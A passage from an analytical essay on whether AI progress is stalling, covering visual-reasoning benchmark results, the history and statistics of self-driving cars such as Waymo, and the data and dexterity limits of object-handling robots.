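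Twenty people between them answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. A later table from Scale Labs gives Gemini 4 Argon 55.4%, but the margin of error on each score is about four points, too large to separate the two models. When Guo and colleagues removed the pictures, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so very little of its original score came from guessing based on the wording of the questions.

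They also sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53%, the model had misread something visible, such as which way a person was facing or how large a gap was. In another 41%, it had failed to infer something outside the picture, such as a motive or an earlier event. Faulty logic accounted for only 5%. Different companies' models tended to go wrong in the same way. When at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80% of their errors had the same cause.

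Some of the 40-point gap comes from how the test defines a correct answer. Annotators drafted 3,466 questions and reviewers kept 15%, rejecting, among others, those on which people disagreed, so people were bound to do well on the remaining questions. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a few of the questions that three leading models got wrong on every attempt. One asks from which side of a landscape painting a traveller with two dogs entered. The official answer is the bottom edge, and the models all answered the lower left, which looks like a near miss. Another asks whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf. The models all said there was too little space, which is plainly wrong because the books would fit in the existing gaps. For questions about what people in a picture think or feel, Guo and colleagues treat the score as a measure of agreement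 with their annotators, not of truth. Still, debatable answers would have to be extremely common to explain a 40-point gap.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test published the following month, had very different results. It contains 544 questions that most people find easy, 316 of them with images. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Four people tried each of the original questions, and 90.8% of their answers were right, so the models did better on this measure.

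Kelly and colleagues were more interested in consistency. They grouped the questions into 136 families of four, each made up of one original and three variants with, say, different names, colours or layout. The scoring goes like this:

1. The model answers each question six separate times. Call the number of correct answers c.
2. The question's score is the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct, which is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. Six correct answers give 1, five give 5/15 or a third, and four give 1/15.
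3. The family's score is the product of its four question scores.

A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right therefore scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%, for that family. The score is deliberately harsh because it estimates how often a model would give sixteen right answers in a row.

| Model | One try | All sixteen | All sixteen, maths and algorithms | All sixteen, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
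| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

The five models average 85.8% on the sixteen-answer measure. If their mistakes were random, a 97% success rate on each answer would give only about 61% (0.97 to the sixteenth power). They do better because they repeatedly fail the same few questions and get the rest right nearly every time. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while hardly any failed the other three.

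Nobody tested people on the sixteen-answer version, so there is no human score to compare with the 85.8%. The 90.8% isn't comparable because it was measured with one try instead of sixteen.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. Images appear in 58% of the questions, so a question with an image was at least about twice as likely to be answered wrongly as one without. The most common errors were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounts (23%), and more than half of the miscounts were near misses. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, appeared in about a sixth of the failures. The mathematician's list from 2015 also included crowded scenes and hidden objects, so at least some of these weaknesses are old.

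These percentages mostly reflect the weaker models, because the top five gave only about 500 of the 5,552 wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, did about equally well on vision, on spatial questions, and on reasoning and language. It did clearly better only on maths.

Machines also struggle with different things than people do. On the candidate questions, before Kelly and colleagues removed the ones that people struggled with, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on maths and algorithms (76%). On the final questions, models did best on maths (98%) and worst on vision (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and machine accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse in the categories that people found easier, which would not happen if machines saw as people do, only slightly worse.

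### Clocks, and why thinking longer helps less with pictures

Current models can spend extra time reasoning before they answer. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its sixteen-answer score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and algorithms, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

The likely reason is that a model turns a picture into a list of numbers before it starts to reason. If those numbers don't record which key is on top, longer reasoning will not recover that information. In a written puzzle, all the necessary information is in the text, and the extra steps let the model correct its mistakes.

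ClockBench, which Alek Safar launched in September 2025, separates reading a picture from reasoning about it. A model has to read an analogue clock or notice that it shows an impossible time. It then answers follow-up questions about what the clock would show some hours later, what happens if one hand turns by a given angle, and what time it is in another part of the world. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported that models almost always got the follow-up questions right when they had read the time correctly, so their problem was seeing where the hands were.

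An older results table in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* fits this explanation. Of two versions of the same Alibaba Qwen model, the one that answers directly scored 39.4% and the "thinking" one scored 14.4%. Extra reasoning can also lower accuracy on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. On questions about what happened before a picture was taken, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 64% to 50% from one effort setting to the next, although most of its other scores held steady or rose.

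If models fail mainly because they misread the picture at first, looking again should help them more than reasoning longer. Guo and colleagues tested this on 388 of their questions, using software that lets a model run code and inspect the picture again. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%. Across four pairings of models and software, failures fell from 944 to 759, mostly because the models recovered cues they had missed or corrected something they had misidentified. Enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth, and depth errors, in which a model takes two objects that overlap in the picture to be lined up in space, hardly decreased (102 to 101).

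Looking at an image repeatedly doesn't always prevent mistakes, either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) describes a task in which models had to estimate a protein's weight from a faint spot on a laboratory image. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly. Grok 4.7 viewed images twenty times and drew grids and reference lines, but answered incorrectly, apparently because it measured from the printed label next to the spot.

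### Leftovers, or a sign that the old tests were narrow?

One can read these results as the last remnants of a problem that is nearly solved. ClockBench is the best case for that reading, because the record covers a full year:

| Date | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| 2026 AI Index | 50.6% (GPT-5.4 High) | 90.1% |
| September 2026 | 66.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol Max) | 90.7% |

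The middle row comes from Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), and the other two come from Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026). The gap between the best model and people shrank from 76 points to 24. Other gaps are closing from one release to the next. On the vision families of *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% and its successor, Fable 5.2, 62.4%. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw an apartment's floor plan from about twenty photographs, which takes considerable spatial understanding. Gemini 4 Carbon has tied the human score of 0.586, on a scale where random plans get 0 and perfect ones get 1.

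Illingworth offers a deflating explanation for the progress on reading clocks. A clock face has one right answer, and anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they like, so the gap closed once someone made a benchmark for it. If progress works this way, developers are fixing weaknesses one at a time, and each new test will reveal more.

The scores on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* are evidence that training on the test or on similar material is not the only reason models improve on benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, which was new in the summer of 2026, got 23.5%, Opus 5 got 30.5% and Opus 5.5 got 44.6%. All three were released before the questions were published, so Anthropic can't have trained them on the test. It may have trained them on similar material, but the questions range from social rank to whether a chain is under load, and it would be hard to train for each kind separately.

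Choosing questions because machines fail them also makes a test likely to show people ahead, however good the machines get. Suppose two students each get 90 questions out of 100 right, and a teacher makes a new exam from the ten that the first student missed. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second student will get about nine of the ten right and the first will get none, although they are equally good. Kelly and colleagues built their test in roughly this way. They required that at least one model from a panel of current ones get each question wrong, then dropped a family of questions if fewer than three in four people could solve its original question. They acknowledge that the result is not a sample of everyday questions. The bias is milder than in the example, because 16 of the 18 models they scored came out after they had finished collecting questions, but it still makes machines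 look worse than they would on ordinary pictures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* relied on human reviewers and does not seem to have selected questions for model failures, so its much larger gap is more informative.

When machines reach the top of a benchmark, researchers retire it and write a new one about whatever machines still get wrong. People will therefore be far ahead on some test for as long as researchers can find tasks that machines do badly, so the existence of such a test is poor evidence of a stall. How fast scores on the test rise is much better evidence, and in 2026 they were rising fast.

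This evidence does not support the old claim that machine vision is superhuman. Two models with the same ImageNet score differed by 40 points on ObjectNet, which shows that ImageNet measured something narrower than sight, and the things that are hard for the newest models still differ from those that are hard for people. The conclusion that machines could see as well as people was wrong in 2015 and, if *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is even roughly right, would still be wrong at the end of 2026. But anybody who took the 2019 ObjectNet results as proof that neural networks could not cope with odd angles was shown to be wrong in less than two years.

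## What do self-driving cars show about the time from demonstration to dependable use?

A van drove itself along a German motorway in 1987, but the general public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020. Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of machine perception being used outside the laboratory, partly because California makes companies report their trips and collisions.

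### From Munich to Phoenix

Ernst Dickmanns and his team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had a van that travelled 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour while the people inside kept their hands off the controls. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounted the drive in a January 2018 essay.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, then held three contests. In March 2004 it offered a million dollars for crossing 142 miles of the Mojave Desert without a human driver, and the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon, got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours. The desert had no traffic, so for the November 2007 contest DARPA used a mock town where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and avoid one another. Six of the eleven finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon won.

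Google started its own project in 2009 and later renamed it Waymo. Brooks rode in one of its cars on a California freeway in 2012. Andrej Karpathy, whose ImageNet score became the usual human baseline, had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close to ready. In 2015 a blind man rode alone in one through Austin. Waymo began running cars with nobody in them on public roads in Phoenix in late 2017, and opened driverless rides there to the public in October 2020.

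Companies had promised more, and sooner:

| Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Volunteers in Phoenix could ride in 2017, with a safety driver. Driverless rides opened to the public in 2020. |
| General Motors, 2017: a commercial robotaxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022. GM stopped funding the service in 2024. |
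| Tesla, 2019: more than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | In mid-2026 Tesla's taxis still had a human inside or following in another car. |

Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* is the source for the last outcome. Google made the most modest promise and came closest to keeping it, about three years late on a strict reading. Tesla's promise was about scale, and it missed by far the most.

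### Half a million rides a week

Waymo grew quickly once it had a working service. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* adds figures of 50,000 for May 2024 and 500,000 for March 2026. Rides doubled about every five months until April 2025, and the next doubling took eleven months. eWeek had calculated that at the earlier pace Waymo could reach a million rides a week by early 2026, but it reached half that number.

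Waymo (2025) set the same target for the end of 2026 and will almost certainly miss it. In November 2026 a spokesperson still put weekly rides at "over half a million", according to the forecasting site FutureSearch, which itself estimates between 550,000 and 700,000. FutureSearch bases its estimate partly on a 50% rise in weekly driverless miles since the second quarter, but miles are currently a poor guide to rides. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that miles in California rose 18% in the third quarter while rides fell 3%, and that cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the distance. September was still a record month in the state, with about 357,000 rides a week, 50% more than a year earlier.

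Waymo's fleet is small. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put it at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, and recall filings the next month covered 4,488. About half the cars operate in San Francisco (more than 1,200) or Los Angeles (more than 900), based on Bloomberg estimates reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026).

China has a service similar in size to Waymo's. According to Stanford HAI, Baidu's Apollo Go completed 11 million driverless rides in 2025, 175% more than the year before. Waymo provided 15 million that year.

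Neither number shows that the business is profitable. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's share of the loss.

### What a perfect ride proves

Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described the years after a good demonstration as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine. The second nine is 99%, the third 99.9%, and each takes about as much work as the one before.

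Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires a tenfold cut in failures. If failures halve every two years, roughly the pace of the ImageNet contest, that takes 2 × log₂ 10, or about 6.6 years.

The table shows a hypothetical prototype improving from one mistake every 100 miles to one every 400,000 miles, which is Patel's figure for human drivers. His figure is loose, since he equates it with seven years of driving, which would mean 57,000 miles a year. The table assumes that mistakes are spread randomly along the road. The last column uses a fleet that drives 6 million miles a week, the figure FutureSearch reports for Waymo in late November 2026.

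| Miles per mistake | Years needed, halving every 2 years | Chance of a flawless 10-mile demonstration | Mistakes a week across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 90% | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 99% | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 99.9% | 600 |
| 100,000 | 19.9 | 99.99% | 60 |
| 400,000 | 23.9 | Over 99.99% | 15 |

A car 4,000 times worse than a human driver would give a perfect demonstration nine times out of ten. Karpathy's ride was therefore weak evidence that the car was nearly ready, and he now says he is "extremely unimpressed" by demonstrations.

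The two-year halving time may be too long for driving. Karpathy guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, which would mean that failures halved every six to nine months. At that rate, the full improvement in the table would take six to nine years. But he said he was unsure of the number, and nobody outside Waymo knows how often the car he rode in made mistakes.

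### Why the last part took longest

Each extra nine of reliability takes more work than the one before, because mistakes get harder to find as they become rarer. To collect 100 examples of a mistake that happens once every 100 miles, engineers need 10,000 miles of driving. For a mistake that happens once every 400,000 miles, they need 40 million. Simulation reduces the driving needed, but engineers can only simulate situations they have met or thought of.

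Roadworks are a good example because they change the road overnight and no two are quite alike. In November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways after similar incidents in May, and had begun returning them at the end of July after making fixes. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called this "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving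 cars*, 2026).

Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault that sends three of them into a work zone is probably present in thousands. That can be a reason to keep the whole fleet off the freeway, whereas nobody would ban all human drivers because three of them made the same mistake. One bad failure can therefore delay a company by years. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and GM gave up on the service the following year.

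Companies also have to prove that their cars are safe, which takes a long time for fatal crashes because they are so rare. There is roughly one death per 80 million miles driven on American roads. If self-driving cars had the same death rate, the probability of driving n miles without a death would be e^(−n/80,000,000), which falls below 5% once n exceeds 80 million × ln 20, or about 240 million miles. A hundred test cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would need 48 years to cover that distance, and the result would only count if nobody had died and the software had stayed much the same. A company therefore needs a large fleet to gather the evidence quickly, which means expanding before it has proved that its cars are safe. Waymo's fleet now drives 240 million miles in about forty weeks.

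Counting more common types of crash avoids this problem. Waymo (2026) compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas over more than 220 million miles, up to March 2026. The cars were in 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 82% fewer with any reported injury.

This is good evidence about city streets, although Waymo did the analysis itself. It is much weaker evidence about driving elsewhere, because the cars in the dataset drove only on urban roads that the company had already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The freeway ban came only months after these results, so a fleet can have an excellent average and still handle one rare situation badly.

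### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks people make bad predictions because they confuse processes that run at different speeds. In Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he separates four of them:

1. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. A rush of improvements often follows, with a major one every six months or so.
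2. Hype rises and falls within a few years, mostly regardless of what the technology can do.
3. Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption takes twenty years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
4. Reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of use at scale.

On this account, people commonly see improvements every six months in the first stage and wrongly expect the third and fourth stages to go as fast. Self-driving is his main hardware example. The night before he wrote, a Waymo car dropped him somewhere other than his house after he had spent more than twenty minutes on the line with customer support.

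Brooks's durations are uncertain because he picked the examples and because each duration depends on the starting date. Self-driving has taken 39 years so far counting from Dickmanns's van, 19 from the last DARPA contest, and six from the first public driverless service. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which everyone in his examples had made. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show whether the cycles are getting shorter. Measuring adoption times for many technologies could settle that.

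His claim about scale is better supported. The United States has about 260 million cars. If Waymo's fleet doubled every year from 4,488, it would take a little over nine years to reach 1% of that number, although a taxi can do the work of several private cars. Waymo reportedly plans to grow faster, to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

### Lasers, maps and people on call

Waymo also had help from laser scanners and detailed maps, so its success is a poor measure of how well computers see. The scanners measure distance by timing the reflection of a light pulse. If the light comes back after 200 nanoseconds, the object is 30 metres away. The software doesn't have to work out that distance from a flat picture, which is one of the hard parts of vision. The maps already show where the lanes and traffic lights are, so the software can mainly look for whatever is moving or has changed.

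The cars also rely on staff, whom Brooks divides into separate crews: one to talk to passengers, another to send the car instructions, such as ignoring a traffic light during a power cut, and a third to go out and shut a door left open. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's Californian cars stopped for remote assistance of the second kind 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about once every 200 miles. They had a collision, counting any contact however minor, about once every 167,000 miles.

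Cars still need help about 800 times as often as they hit things, so they are near the top of the table above if they must never need help and near the bottom if they only have to avoid collisions. At one halving every two years, closing that gap would take 19 years. Not every stop would have ended in a failure, so 19 years overstates the time the staff saved, but they clearly let Waymo open years before its cars could manage alone. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, names the rate of human intervention as the measure that will decide whether self-driving succeeds. Interventions per mile did not change between the second and third quarters, while collisions per mile fell by about 40%.

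Karpathy thinks the extra equipment gave Waymo an early start but left it with a service that loses money. He used to run Tesla's approach, which relies on cameras, and he expects it to spread further. The record of Tesla's taxis does not yet support that prediction.

Patel raised a different objection, that self-driving may be a bad guide to how long other uses of AI will take. He suggested that much of the decade went into building basic perception and some common sense, such as understanding a person who waves traffic round an obstacle. Current models that learn from text and images already have much of this ability, so using them in a new field might be more like taking a finished self-driving car to another city, which is hard but not a ten-year job. Karpathy only partly agreed, because the models still make mistakes and have many gaps. *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, on which the best models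 get barely more than half the questions right, supports his point about gaps. Patel's argument is stronger for jobs where a mistake does little harm, since most of the delay in driving came from mistakes that could kill somebody.

### A delay without a stall

The number of public driverless rides stayed near zero from 2012 to 2019, though the cars improved throughout. Waymo had to tell California how often its test drivers took over because of a fault or for safety, and the rate fell from about once per 1,200 miles in its 2015 report to about once per 13,000 in 2019. That implies the rate halved about every 14 months, faster than errors fell in the ImageNet contest. The exact pace is doubtful because companies had some freedom in deciding what to report and the mix of roads changed, but reporting alone can't easily explain a tenfold fall.

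Self-driving cars are evidence of a long delay between capability and use. About six years passed between Karpathy's perfect ride and the first public service, and another six before Waymo was providing half a million rides a week, but progress didn't stall in either period.

For someone forecasting when machines will replace drivers, a car that makes a mistake every 1,200 miles can't really drive, so the wait was for capability, and the forecast should be about reliability from the start. This doesn't support the argument for a stall, because reliability kept improving. A forecaster in 2019 would have learned far more from the miles between takeovers than from the number of passengers.

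## Will progress on robots that handle objects stall?

A general stall looks unlikely over the next few years, because success rates on handling tasks are still rising from one model to the next. The best-supported doubts are about robot hands.

A robot that handles objects, such as one that empties a dishwasher, has much less room for error than a self-driving car, which only has to avoid touching things. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI, point out that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. They found that companies were already using robots to deliver food, inspect underwater pipelines and drive mine trucks, but that most handling jobs outside warehouses were still at the laboratory stage.

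### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, gave the best-known account of this gap in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers or pass an intelligence test at an adult's level, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the human brain specialise in them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it seems harder than it is because people are not yet very good at it.

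This explanation gives no estimate of how long the old skills will take to reproduce, and it fits some of them badly. Recognising faces is also an old skill, yet the miss rate of face recognition programs fell from 20% to 0.3% in eight years. Engineers can train a network on examples from people who already have these abilities, whereas evolution had to find them by trial and error.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has objected that the paradox reflects which tasks researchers chose to compare. Suppose that half of 100 tasks are easy for people, half are easy for machines, and the two are unrelated. About 25 tasks will be easy for both, 25 hard for both, and 50 easy for one and hard for the other. Nobody writes papers about the tasks that are easy for both, and few people work on those that seem hopeless for both. If researchers discuss only the other 50, whatever is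 easy for people will always look hard for machines.

The negative correlation between human and machine accuracy on *Humanity's First Exam* has the same problem, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that people found easy and at least one model got wrong. So the paradox is almost untested as a general law. Whether or not it is true, robots handle objects much worse than people do, and anyone predicting a stall needs specific reasons to expect that to continue.

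### From a picture to a movement

Most of the leading systems are vision-language-action models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains that these replace the older chain of separate programs for seeing, planning and moving with a single network. One example is π0.7, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. It works roughly like this:

1. Cameras on the robot's body and wrists take pictures, and a person types an instruction such as "fold the towel".
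2. A network that has already learned from images and text on the web turns the pictures, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints into lists of numbers.
3. A smaller network uses those numbers to produce the next 50 movement commands, which on most of the company's robots cover one second.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands while the network prepares the next batch from newer pictures.

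Training relies largely on human demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images and movements. Developers then adjust the network until its commands match the person's. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company also used videos of people and recordings of robots working on their own. It labelled each recording for speed and quality so that the model could learn from clumsy attempts without copying them.

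Training robots to copy people has a built-in weakness, because people who demonstrate a task well rarely show how to recover from a mistake such as knocking over a cup. A small mistake can therefore put the robot in a situation it has no examples of, where a larger mistake is more likely.

### A hundred thousand years of data

Demonstrations are scarce because robot companies have to pay people to produce them. The text and video that language models needed were already on the web, as Brooks observes in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*.

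Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded Ambi Robotics, a maker of parcel-sorting machines, estimated the shortage of robot training data in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of demonstrations, which many people and robots had collected in just under a year. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as the vision-language model was trained on would take about 100,000 years.

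Like the fractional-progress method, this calculation assumes a constant pace. Goldberg does not expect one. He thinks general-purpose robots will eventually be common, and uses the number to argue that companies should put simpler robots to work now and record what they do. The answer changes enormously with the rate of collection:

| Rate of collection | Data per year | Time to reach 100,000 years of data |
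|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's largest dataset | 1 year | 100,000 years |
| Ambi's sorting machines (22 years of data in four years) | 5.5 years | 18,000 years |
| AgiBot, a Chinese company (about 100 remote-controlled humanoids, up to 17 hours a day) | 71 years | 1,400 years |
| All 15,000 or so humanoids shipped in 2025, if each recorded eight hours a day | 5,000 years | 20 years |
| One year of data at first, doubling annually | Rising | 17 years |

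The AgiBot figures come from Stanford HAI. The number of humanoids comes from Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

The gap looks even smaller in dollars. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours. If operators earned $20 an hour, wages would total about $17.5 billion, less than Anthropic would spend on computing in six months at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The robots would cost extra. A company could raise that much if investors believed the result would be a general-purpose robot, so the main question is whether more data would produce one.

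More data might not help if it is all alike. A robot would learn little about handling trousers from a million recordings of the same towel. Goldberg notes that industry has thousands of robots working around the clock but saves little of their data, partly because they repeat the same few movements.

### Does more data help?

Researchers have measured how robot performance depends on data much less thoroughly than they have for image models. The evidence so far suggests that variety matters more than volume. Physical Intelligence trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. The version without the most varied data did much worse on short tasks for which the company had collected no data. In earlier work, the company used data from about 104 homes to train a model to tidy rooms. Rivière and Denain report that in new homes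 it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes. If about a hundred homes are almost enough for tidying, the data needed for other chores could total far less than Goldberg's 100,000 years. However, the robot still often failed on its first try.

The Toyota Research Institute ran a larger comparison, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. A model trained broadly and then adjusted to each task matched or beat specialist models on nearly every task. This result supports broad training but doesn't show how fast performance rises as the dataset grows. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told an interviewer that capabilities were rising "more than linearly" with data, according to BusinessGhana. He has a company to promote, and nobody outside it can check his claim.

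Developers also hope to avoid collecting so much robot data by using videos of people. Figure and Tesla film people doing chores and train their humanoid robots on the footage. By Goldberg's estimates, YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, a third of the total he says robots need. But training a robot requires exact data on how the fingers moved in three dimensions and how hard they pressed. The fingers' positions are difficult to recover from a flat picture, and the pressure is mostly invisible.

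Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) makes the same objection and proposes recording hands in three dimensions, with touch sensors where possible. Robots might also need less of this kind of data. Image generators train on billions of flat pictures, while one leading generator of three-dimensional objects needed fewer than a million examples. This is only a hint, because generating objects is a different task from handling them. For now, video is probably most useful for teaching a robot what a finished job looks like and what order to do the steps in.

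Training in simulation has already made robots much better at walking. Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin told AIhub (2026) that humanoids at the RoboCup football contest used to fall over constantly and need people following them around. Most modern humanoids learn to walk in simulation, and 55 humanoid teams competed at RoboCup in 2026. At a separate event in Beijing that year, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than the human world record. These gains broke from the earlier trend in a skill that Moravec had counted among the hardest.

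Simulation has helped less with handling objects, because whether a grasp holds depends on friction and slight bending at the point of contact. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A simulation that gets the contact slightly wrong can train a robot to do something that works only in the simulation. Goldberg calls accurate simulation of handling a grand challenge, and there is no sign yet that anyone has met it.

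### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks accepts that learning from data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. But in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that dexterity is different because companies are collecting the wrong data. They record where the fingers went but little or nothing about touch and force. He considers it fantasy to expect robots to match human dexterity within decades. Brooks also runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he bothers with them when humanoids are coming.

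Brooks has strong historical evidence. An MIT student had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks in 1961. Since the mid-1960s, the usual robot hand has been a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, and one German manufacturer sells more than a thousand varieties of it. According to Brooks, nobody has built a hand with jointed fingers that is strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

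The human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and two dozen ways to bend. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, adds that some robot hands now match it on one measure. A few have as many as 27 directions of movement, and others have thousands of sensors in one fingertip, but the sensors don't survive heavy use. No robot hand combines flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability.

Google DeepMind's results from July 2026 support these doubts. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2* lists success rates for a humanoid with five-fingered hands: 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, but 36% for screwing one in, 44% for tying a rubbish bag and 40% for sealing a plastic food bag. A different robot with simple two-fingered grippers managed 89.6% on precise insertion tasks. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* suggests that the bulb results differ so much because unscrewing is forgiving, while screwing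 in requires the hand to keep the bulb aligned as it turns. The two kinds of hand were tested on different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the more complicated hand wasn't an advantage yet.

Brooks also argues that learning succeeded with speech and images because of how engineers processed the signals, and that touch has no comparable tradition of recording and processing. Image networks had convolution, and speech recognisers learned from sound that engineers had first split into frequency bands, using methods that telephone companies had developed by studying what people need to hear.

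This part is less convincing. Later image models, including those of Zhai and colleagues, mostly do without convolution and learn the structure from data. A good way of encoding touch would surely help, but vision models needed convolution less as data and computing power grew.

Robots have also done more without touch than the essay would suggest. Brooks cited a "robot Olympics", a list by his colleague Benjie Holson of fifteen chores that any eight-year-old can do. Within about five months, Physical Intelligence had robots with two-fingered grippers attempting chores from the list, including opening a lock with a key, which Holson had called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". Rivière and Denain put the average success rate at about 52%, mostly with less than nine hours of training data per task. The robot took about five times as long as a person to turn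 the key, and nobody showed it opening a different lock.

These results show that robots can get better at handling objects even with poor hands. They don't refute Brooks, who was writing about humanoids with humanlike hands. People can also change the objects to suit the robots. Brooks describes how parcel companies adopted soft packaging that suction cups can grip easily. A permanent shortage of good robot hands would limit robots in kitchens and workshops far more than in warehouses.

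### Tasks nobody demonstrated

If robots can do only what somebody has shown them, each new chore will need its own demonstrations. Newsroom America reports that today's best systems are very likely to fail on anything outside their training data, and that researchers disagree about whether more data would fix this. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, called that idea fundamentally flawed. Yann LeCun said in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful.

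π0.7 is the best evidence against them. Physical Intelligence asked a robot to put a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had collected no demonstrations of. The robot made a few false starts, did part of the job and didn't finish. When a person talked it through the steps ("open the air fryer", "pick up the sweet potato"), it did much better. The company then trained a second model on those spoken instructions, and with that model giving the orders the robot could do the task alone. Nobody had to steer its arms at any stage.

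The company later searched its training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related footage from a public dataset. This weakens the claim that the task was new, though closing an air fryer is different from loading a potato into one. The dataset is so large that even the company can't easily tell what the model was trained on.

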